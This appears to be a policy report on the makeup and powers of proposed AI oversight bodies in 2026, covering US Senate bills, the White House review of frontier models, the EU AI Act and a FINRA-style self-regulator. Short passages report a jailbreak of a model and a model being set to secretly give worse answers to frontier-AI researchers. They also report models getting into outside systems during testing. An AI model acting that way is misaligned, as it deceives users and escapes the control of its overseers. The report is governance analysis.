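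Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced in July as S.5061, has the most detailed membership rules of the 2026 federal bills. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury and the directors of NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would also appoint people from outside government, including technical experts who work with AI developers, technical experts who don't, and people who know how to design tests for models.

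The bill sets no number for any of these groups. A secretary could appoint six engineers from AI companies and one independent professor, or the reverse. Members would serve for up to three years, with one possible reappointment, and elect their own chair. When someone left early, the chair would nominate a replacement from the same group where feasible, and the rest of the board would vote. Every member would need a top-secret security clearance or lose the seat. Clearances would let the board discuss real threats, but they can take a long time to get, and some good candidates from advocacy groups might not get or want one.

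Members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and sit out any decision from which they or their employer would "directly and materially benefit." This rule would work well when the board judges one company's model, but it would be harder to apply when the board writes a general standard. Suppose the board is choosing the score on a hacking test above which a model counts as dangerous, and one member's employer has a model just below the proposed threshold. Lowering the threshold would cost the employer money, but it would also affect several competitors, so the member could argue that the employer would not benefit directly from leaving it unchanged.

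The board would decide which capabilities pose a serious risk and recommend good practice, but it could not refuse a model. Its meetings could be closed to the public whenever they touched on companies' confidential business information. A developer would have to register its model and give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 a day. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, points out that the government would not have to approve the release and the company would not have to fix anything the NSA found.

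### The bill that one senator stopped

On September 24, 2026, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Warner planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and told reporters that it "probably won't happen." He made the request on September 29, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, which has had Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill since it was introduced.

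The objection stopped the bill five days after its introduction. If nobody had objected, the Senate would have passed it without a committee hearing, where a union or a consumer group might have asked for a role. Fast procedures make sense in an emergency, but they leave the drafting to the senators and the people they already listen to.

Slower routes were not working either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators who wanted a power to block unsafe models also planned to give AI companies a legal duty of care and to override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators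 could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups tried to influence these bills by sending Senate leaders a joint letter (ARI, 2026). They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. Their minimum demands did not include a public seat, although these groups were the most likely to fill one. Perhaps they assumed that a government regulator would represent the public, or thought that a fight over seats would sink the bill.

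### The seats compared

| Body | Who fills it | Seats reserved for industry | Seats reserved for consumers, workers or civil society | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley oversight body (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Licenses |
| Energy Department program (2025) | Secretary of Energy runs it | None | None | Whether a developer has complied |
| Warren-Graham commission (2023) | President appoints 5, Senate confirms | None | None | Platform licenses |
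| Bennet's commission (2023) | President appoints 5, Senate confirms | None | None | Rules for platforms |
| Bennet's Code Council (2023) | 18 members from three groups | Yes | Yes, for public-interest groups | Proposals only |
| SB 1047 board (2024) | Governor 5, Assembly speaker 2, Senate Rules Committee 2 | 1, plus 1 for open source | None, but 2 seats open to anyone | Approval of regulations |
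| New York council (A3356) | 12 officials including the chair, 4 appointees | 4 | None | Advice only |
| ControlAI's board | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Thresholds and shutdowns |
| ControlAI's advisory group | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Advice only |
| CAISI, under the Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Commerce appoints the director | None | None | Licenses for auditors |
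| Under Secretary, under the FRONTIER Act (2026) | Secretary of Commerce appoints | None | None | Registration and oversight |
| AI Risk Board, under S.5061 (2026) | Five officials choose at least 1 each, and Commerce adds outsiders | Yes, no fixed number | None | Which capabilities count as risky |

### What a seat is worth

A consumer advocate with one of five seats on a licensing commission would decide the outcome only when the other four commissioners split evenly. Those four can vote yes or no in 16 ways, six of which are even splits, so if everyone voted by coin toss, she would decide 37.5% of cases. On a nine-member commission, the other eight would split evenly in 70 of 256 ways, and she would decide about 27% of cases.

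Voting blocs matter more than the size of the board, because commissioners don't vote at random. If the president's three appointees on a five-member commission always agree, the other two will never decide a vote. On California's board, the governor's five appointees could have outvoted the legislature's four. But a commissioner in the minority can still do things that an outside group can't do without help, such as read confidential files, question applicants and publish a dissent that a court or newspaper may use.

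The department could grant a license even if New York's council voted 16 to 0 against it, so an advisory seat is valuable mainly for what its holder learns and how early. That favors members who can act on the information outside the council. A company that hears about a draft rule it dislikes can hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight it, while a small charity may only be able to write a letter. Publishing the council's advice would help the charity, especially if the department had to give reasons for ignoring it.

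When an agency has a single head, control of it depends on one appointment. A president who chose a consumer advocate as administrator would give the public more power than any minority seat could, but the next president could appoint an AI executive. A single administrator can also decide quickly and is clearly responsible for the decision, which is useful when a company is about to release a dangerous model. For ordinary licensing decisions, a commission is more likely to hear an objection before it acts, because at least some of its members probably owe nothing to the person in charge.

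### Firing a commissioner

Agency members also have less power if the president can fire them. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That ruling protected members of federal commissions for decades. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court refused to extend the protection to the single director of a powerful agency. A president can therefore fire the head of any one-person agency described above for any reason.

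Commissioners' protection from being fired by the president weakened in 2025. In March, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming misconduct, and the commission kept operating with only Republicans. In May, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of labor and employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. It reasoned that the president may generally remove officers who exercise executive power, but suggested that the Federal Reserve was different. In September, the Court let him keep Slaughter out of office during her lawsuit as well, and in December it heard argument on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

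An AI commission would issue and revoke licenses and impose fines, which are executive powers by almost any definition. Drafters of a bill should therefore assume that a president could dismiss its members at will. The limit of three members from one party would then offer little protection, because a president who couldn't appoint a fourth ally could still fire the two opponents and leave their seats empty. A president could also dismiss a public member the same day that member voted against licensing a company with allies in the White House.

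One argument for this arrangement is that voters cannot vote out a commissioner, but they can punish a president for what an agency does. A regulator that nobody can remove may also end up listening mostly to the companies it deals with every day. The weakness is that presidential elections involve hundreds of issues, and few people will choose a president based on who sits on an AI commission.

Congress can't easily solve the problem by sharing out the appointments, as California planned to do. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people whom congressional leaders appoint cannot enforce federal law. A federal bill could let the Speaker of the House or a group of unions choose members of an advisory council, but not the officials who grant licenses. The federal seats most independent of the president are therefore likely to have the least power. These cases don't bind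 state governments in the same way, so New York or California has more room to experiment.

### Two systems in force

China already requires something close to a license. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services open to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, through its provincial office. Officials test the model before accepting the filing, and the service cannot open without their acceptance. By the end of 2024, they had accepted filings for 302 services.

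Officials make the decisions, and there are no seats for outsiders. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership. The public and companies could comment on a draft of the rules in April 2023, and the final version was noticeably less strict. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version calls for effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempts research and internal systems that the public cannot use.

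China's testing standard lists 31 risks. They include discrimination and privacy violations, which ControlAI's scheme leaves out, and speech that undermines the state. Chinese users may therefore get some protection from a biased chatbot even though no one represents them. But they also get a chatbot that avoids criticizing the government, and have no representative who could object.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives outsiders formal seats but lets developers release general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without prior approval. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

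Article 67 of the Act creates an advisory forum. The Commission appoints its members for two years, extendable to four. They must include industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, universities and civil society, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Under the Act's preamble, civil society includes employers' groups and trade unions. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, its cybersecurity agency and the three European standards bodies are permanent members. The balance requirement goes further than any of the American bills, although the law sets no exact numbers and the Commission chooses which civil society groups to appoint.

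A separate scientific panel advises on the most capable models. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts, who must be independent of every AI developer and must publish a declaration of their interests. An engineer from a frontier developer therefore could not sit on this panel, though one could sit on Warner's board. The rule excludes some of the people who know the newest models best, which the Commission can partly make up for by demanding documents and access from the companies.

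Unlike the forum, the panel can also send the Commission a formal alert if its experts believe that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which may lead to an investigation. The forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them. If a trade union on the forum were worried about a new model, it could raise the matter at one of the forum's meetings, which the Act requires at least twice a year, but it would need to persuade the panel or the Commission to act.

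## The US government's review of new models in 2026 and who was consulted

While Congress debated who should run a licensing body, the White House began influencing the release of new models without one. Over six months it issued an executive order, barred foreigners from using two models, agreed on a review procedure that it has not published, and collected voluntary promises. Officials worked these out with AI companies. US unions and civil society groups had no equivalent of the EU's advisory forum through which to join the discussion.

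### The June order

President Trump nearly signed the order in May. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) says the White House invited top AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says the postponement reportedly followed calls to Trump from David Sacks, his former AI "czar", and other technology leaders. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Those officials evidently knew the draft's terms early enough to bargain over them.

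Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The review it describes, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns only models that are good at hacking. Agencies had 60 days to set it up, and it would work in three steps:

1. Officials assess a model with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
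2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can use it to secure important systems.

All of this is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory license. The law firm A&O Shearman points out in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Being chosen could be worth a lot of money, since a software company with early access can fix weaknesses that its competitors don't yet know about.

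The order directs agencies to design the review "with AI developers." It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as possible users of security tools, and does not mention consumer groups or unions.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with strict safeguards against misuse, to the public on June 9. Within days, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to sources cited in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

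Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against this in a series of tense calls with officials. The officials then imposed export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the controls covered every foreign national, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes these events in *Leviathan Waking*, a June 16 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

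Outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified this. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and objected to recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the method amounted to asking Fable to "fix this code", and that older models easily found the same weaknesses. Officials thought Amazon's findings were enough proof of a threat to national security. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that one official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

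Anthropic flew staff to Washington, and they met officials the following Monday. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies, apparently at the government's request. *The Once And Future Fable #5* (Don't Worry About the Vase) reports that by June 30 more than 100 American institutions had regained access to Mythos, but the public could use neither Fable nor GPT-5.6. Both companies have since released more capable models to the public.

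Amazon's chief executive could get the White House to act within days, and Anthropic could argue its case to members of the Cabinet. There was no procedure for a small business that had built its product on Fable to object to the shutdown, or for someone who agreed with the officials to ask that the models stay offline longer.

### The framework nobody outside could read

The agencies' 60 days ended on August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly reviewed a draft of the framework before then. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

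On August 4 the White House presented the framework to the leading AI companies, which agreed to it. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the administration does not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who spoke to journalists. Those people say it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.

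Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's own employees have limited access. Limiting employees' access could be valuable because Anderljung and colleagues worried in 2023 about models that companies use internally and never release, and most state and federal measures since then pay little attention to such models.

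Officials discussed the framework with only a handful of companies, and smaller labs feared that it would help those companies. Some of these labs publish their models' weights, and the framework apparently excludes such models. This spares the labs a review and may help them catch up, but it could also lead customers to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer for a review. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

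Without the text, other critics could not object to particular clauses, and they disagreed about what they wanted instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors binding rules, wrote on X, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Representative Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency whose decisions people could see and question.

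### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had gotten into outside systems during testing. On September 29, the day Senator Cruz blocked Warner's testing bill, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon, whose complaint had led to the Fable shutdown, did not sign.

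The accord describes four layers of control at each company. The developer monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, in training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord is almost certainly the same document that some accounts call the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the same six companies signed it after the same meeting, and it has the same four parts. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also calls it the Joint Commitment. The August framework is separate, because it deals with the government's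 review of a model before release, while the accord concerns the companies' own controls and covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

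Directors on the board committee ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders rather than to outsiders. Each company also hires its own auditor. The public would probably learn of a failed audit only if the company or the White House chose to disclose it.

### The December deadlines

The administration formed an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and it formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Each company has promised to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies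 will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Still, hiring an auditor by a set date is a specific promise, so journalists can at least ask each company in January whether it has done so.

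### The people in the room

| Step | Officials | Companies and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Trump and the White House | Sacks and technology leaders called Trump, and some industry officials sought a shorter review |
| Ban on Fable and Mythos | National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others | Amazon complained, and Anthropic objected |
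| August framework | White House and other officials | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly saw a draft, and Meta, Nvidia and others joined the meeting |
| September accord | Trump | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI |
| December deadlines | Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Michael Kratsios | The same companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI |

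News reports of these steps name no consumer group, labor union or civil rights organization among the participants. The reported lists may be incomplete, and officials could have consulted others privately. But a complaint in August from Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that even this group, which specializes in AI policy, had not seen the framework.

A union official would probably have little to add to a discussion about hacking, because judging a jailbreak takes technical knowledge. But Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that how much catastrophic risk a country should accept is a democratic question, not a technical one like how dangerous a jailbreak is. He borrows this distinction from Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who proposed a registry of frontier models.

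His example of a question about fairness is also from June. Anthropic had set Fable to secretly give worse answers to people working on frontier AI research, and quickly reversed this after users complained. People could see why this was unfair without running a test. The White House meetings dealt with both kinds of question. Officials and executives decided how long the public should wait for a model and who should get it first, and hacking experts have no special authority on either decision.

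### The case for a voluntary and confidential review

The administration can fairly argue that only a voluntary system could be set up quickly. It agreed on a framework with the companies in about two months, while Congress was still arguing over bills. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defenses and keep the country's lead in AI. Trump also told reporters in September that models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them, and gave this as a reason to let companies police themselves.

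Delaying a model's release is expensive for developers. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that profit margins on a new model shrink within a few months, and a 30-day review could take up a good part of that time. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics called the voluntary approach sensible but warned that a process built on classified tests could still turn into informal gatekeeping that favors established companies.

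The government has good reasons to keep some of the review secret. Developers could game published tests, and a list of the hacking skills that most alarm the NSA would interest foreign hackers. Companies are also more likely to hand over an unreleased model if the government protects their trade secrets, as the order requires. But these reasons apply to the tests and the models, and don't explain why the public can't know who conducts a review, how long it lasts or what happens if the company disagrees with the result.

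### Was this already licensing?

Ball argued in June that the order had created "a de facto licensing regime", and that every developer at the frontier now needed "an explicit green light from the government." He announced the same month that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team, which gave him an interest in the question, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But Mowshowitz made the same argument in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, participation would be close to mandatory because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract scrutiny on national security grounds.

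CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the opposite view, that the administration had considered licensing and decided against it. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) took a middle position, that the order rejected an "FDA for AI" while laying the groundwork for a mandatory system. CSIS described the text of the order accurately, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed that it could take a model off the market anyway.

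The government used some of a licensing body's powers when it forced Fable off the market and let selected organizations use Mythos while the public still had no access. But it did not take on a licensing body's duties, and its power had a different legal basis.

A licensing system prohibits an activity unless the developer has permission. No federal law did this for releasing frontier models, so Anthropic was free to release Fable. The export controls came afterward, so they were more like a product recall than a refused license. GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Ball, because OpenAI restricted that model at the government's request, presumably knowing what had happened to Fable. In practice, a developer could ask officials first or risk a ban.

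The system also lacked a standard for passing. The NSA's classified threshold determines which models are powerful enough to review, but neither it nor the order defines what a model must do to be safe enough for release. Ball wrote on June 26 that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The August framework may contain some, but a developer that was not consulted could not prepare for them, and the public could not tell whether officials had applied them equally to Anthropic and to a company the president preferred.

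The order also does not provide for a decision with reasons. It gives the government time with a model but no procedure for approving or rejecting it at the end. Ball points out that when the FDA rejects a drug, it must rely on grounds Congress has set out in law and explain in writing what is wrong. After the Fable shutdown, he complained that he had no text to analyze, only conflicting accounts from the company and the officials.

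A drug company can appeal a decision within the agency and eventually to the courts, but the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic got something like an appeal when its staff met officials in Washington, but a start-up might not get that meeting. People who think a model is too dangerous to release would have nothing to appeal even if they had the right, because under a voluntary review the government never formally decides that a model may go on sale.

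## Industry-funded licensing bodies modeled on FINRA

The White House review had no published standard and no formal decision that anyone could appeal. A self-regulatory organization could provide both. Such an organization is a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry under government supervision, usually with the industry's money. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokerage firms. In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind proposed copying it for AI. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, which may reassure people who worry about industry control, but in November FINRA asked for permission to reverse that balance.

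### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to sell shares to the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and in nearly every case must also join FINRA. There is no rival organization to join, so FINRA can put a firm out of business by expelling it. Membership therefore works much like a license, although a private nonprofit grants it.

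FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms pay most of its costs through annual fees, charges on trades, and fees for the exams that new brokers take. FINRA also does contract work, which brought in $126 million a year according to the Heritage Foundation (2017). Congress does not vote on FINRA's budget, and FINRA can pay specialists more than most government agencies can.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to give customers over 65 an extra warning before selling them a complicated investment. Its staff would draft a rule and its board would vote on it. FINRA would then file the rule with the SEC, which would publish it, take public comments, and approve or reject it. This process is routine, and FINRA (2026) reports that its board approved four rule proposals at a single meeting in June.

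Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners can inspect a firm's records to see whether its brokers gave the warning. If the brokers didn't, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, a section of its by-laws, allows 16 to 25 governors and requires more public than industry governors. The board now has 22 seats, according to FINRA: 11 public, 10 industry and one for the chief executive. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with any brokerage firm. Seven of the industry seats are divided by firm size, with three for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones (FINRA's *Election Notice*, 2026). This gives smaller firms some protection from their largest competitors, since a rule that costs a large bank little could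 ruin a ten-person brokerage.

Richard Ketchum, then FINRA's chief executive, defended the arrangement in a 2010 discussion quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. He thought it important that most board members not have to fear being voted out by the firms they regulate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concludes that FINRA is no longer a true self-regulatory organization, though the bodies it replaced once were. "A FINRA for AI" could therefore mean either an industry that regulates itself or a private regulator that the industry only funds.

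### The price-fixing scandal behind the public seats

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), started in 1939 to regulate trading outside the stock exchanges. The exchanges already policed their own members, and Congress was extending that arrangement, according to the Mercatus Center. NASD set up the Nasdaq stock market in 1971 and then both owned and regulated it.

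Dealers called market makers posted a price at which they would buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they would sell it, hoping to profit from the difference. Prices for most stocks could move in eighths of a dollar, but according to a 1996 SEC report, dealers quoted about 78% of the stocks priced above $10 only in quarters. The gap between their best buying and selling prices therefore couldn't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 of these shares and sold them immediately would lose at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if dealers had narrowed it to an eighth. Some dealers harassed competitors who offered better prices, or refused to trade with them.

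In 1994, two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, drew attention to the missing odd eighths. SEC staff then reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders. The SEC found that NASD had known enough by 1990 to investigate but had failed to do so properly. One reason was that NASD worried more about Nasdaq losing companies to the New York Stock Exchange than about what investors were paying.

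Another reason was that the dealers had great influence inside NASD. Its by-laws already gave investors representation on the board but guaranteed member firms a majority. Committees of people from the industry held much of the daily power. A district committee could decide whether to bring charges against a firm, hear the case, and approve or reject applications for membership.

The New York committee's members came largely from market makers, who disliked competitors that made heavy use of Nasdaq's automated system for small orders. From 1993 the committee encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to trade that way. Some applicants waited a long time, and some had to accept restrictions that were not in NASD's rules. An AI licensing committee of engineers from established developers could similarly obstruct a start-up by asking for one more safety test, and outsiders would struggle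 to tell whether the test was necessary.

In August 1996 the SEC censured NASD, which settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. NASD paid no fine but agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on policing the market. The SEC (1996) order also required "independent public and non-industry" members to fill at least half the seats on NASD's board and several committees, not the public majority reported in the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. "Non-industry" was a broader category than "public" and could include an executive of a company traded on Nasdaq. By then, NASD had given non-industry members a majority on its main board, after an outside committee led by former Senator Warren Rudman recommended at least half.

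The SEC hoped the new members would make NASD more objective and more aware of what investors needed. Its order also gave NASD's staff sole discretion over which cases to bring and how to handle applications, put trained lawyers in charge of disciplinary hearings, and required an internal audit team that reported to a committee with a public chair. Any improvement after 1996 is therefore weak evidence that the public seats themselves helped. Taking applications away from the New York dealers probably helped rejected applicants more than adding a few governors to the national board did.

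NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and the next year it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. The SEC (2007) approved a board with both public and industry governors.

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, has questioned whether some of FINRA's public governors are independent of the securities industry. Its *FINRA Governance Review* found that many had joined the board after long careers in that industry. Academics and former regulators also served, but people known mainly for protecting investors rarely did. PIABA's members earn their living by opposing brokers, so they have an interest in a tougher FINRA. But a governor can have no current business tie to a brokerage and still see most questions as a broker would.

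### FINRA asks for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, including the chief executive. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. Industry governors could also hold a majority on the committees for nominations, finance and regulatory policy, though the audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair.

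The smallest board would have five public governors and seven industry governors, giving the public 41.7% of the seats. The largest would have nine public governors and ten industry governors, giving the public 47.4%. These percentages exclude the chief executive, who also has a seat and can decide a close vote.

Suppose the industry governors want to weaken a rule, the public governors want to keep it, and a tie defeats the proposal:

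| Board | Everyone votes with their group | One member of the larger group is absent | One member of the larger group changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current: 11 public, 10 industry | The proposal fails | The chief executive decides | The chief executive decides |
| Proposed: 9 public, 10 industry | The chief executive decides | The chief executive decides | The proposal fails |
| Proposed: 5 public, 7 industry | The proposal passes | The chief executive decides | The chief executive decides |

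Today's public governors can block a change that the whole industry wants, but only if all 11 attend and agree. They can't pass anything by themselves, because the industry governors and the chief executive can tie the vote at 11 to 11. On a board of 10 industry and 9 public governors, the public governors would need the chief executive's vote to block the same change. On a board of 7 industry and 5 public governors, they would lose 7 to 6 even with that vote.

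These two versions differ in more than the percentages, because the board also hires the chief executive, who breaks ties. An industry majority would therefore have more influence over the tie-breaker.

FINRA argues it no longer needs the old safeguards because it no longer owns a stock market. Professional staff now decide which cases to bring, members don't control the hearings, and the SEC supervises everything. FINRA also says a smaller board would be more efficient and the new rules would bring in more industry expertise and a wider range of firms.

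This argument is partly right. The worst conflict in 1996 came from the NASD's ownership of Nasdaq, and an industry majority on the board would not put dealers back in charge of applications. But brokers still have an interest in how much FINRA charges them and how strictly it protects their customers, and the board votes on both. An industry majority on the nominations committee could also favor public candidates the firms find agreeable. A governor who serves nine years has more time to learn the business, but also to form friendships with people in it.

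The SEC published the request on November 10. FINRA is separately asking for relief from the part of the 1996 order that governs its board and committees. If the SEC agrees to both, FINRA can make the changes without an act of Congress, because the statute requires only that at least one director represent issuers (companies that sell shares) and investors. Congress could better protect an AI body's public majority by writing the number of seats and the definition of a public member into the law.

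### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for a US standards body to test frontier models. He said it could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

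At first, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once these tests had proved reliable, the body would move to model approval, and no one could deploy a frontier model in the United States until it had passed. The rules would cover foreign models and those with published weights, but would exempt any model that scored below the frontier on the body's benchmarks.

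Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough, a power FINRA has never needed. Government supervision would make a slowdown much easier to arrange, because competitors who privately agree to delay their products normally risk breaking antitrust law.

According to the essay, the board should include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives." Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent members would hold a majority, and that many of them would have credentials such as the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other members would come from industry, government and the open-source community. Neither the essay nor the interview mentions a seat for consumers or workers.

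Independent experts can serve the public well, but that does not make them its representatives. A Turing Award winner may know a lot about neural networks and nothing about how the next model would affect a translator or a call-center worker. The proposal also does not define "independent". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award for 2018, worked at Google until 2023. A rule against current business ties, like FINRA's, might have admitted him right after he left, while a rule requiring five years away from the industry would not have.

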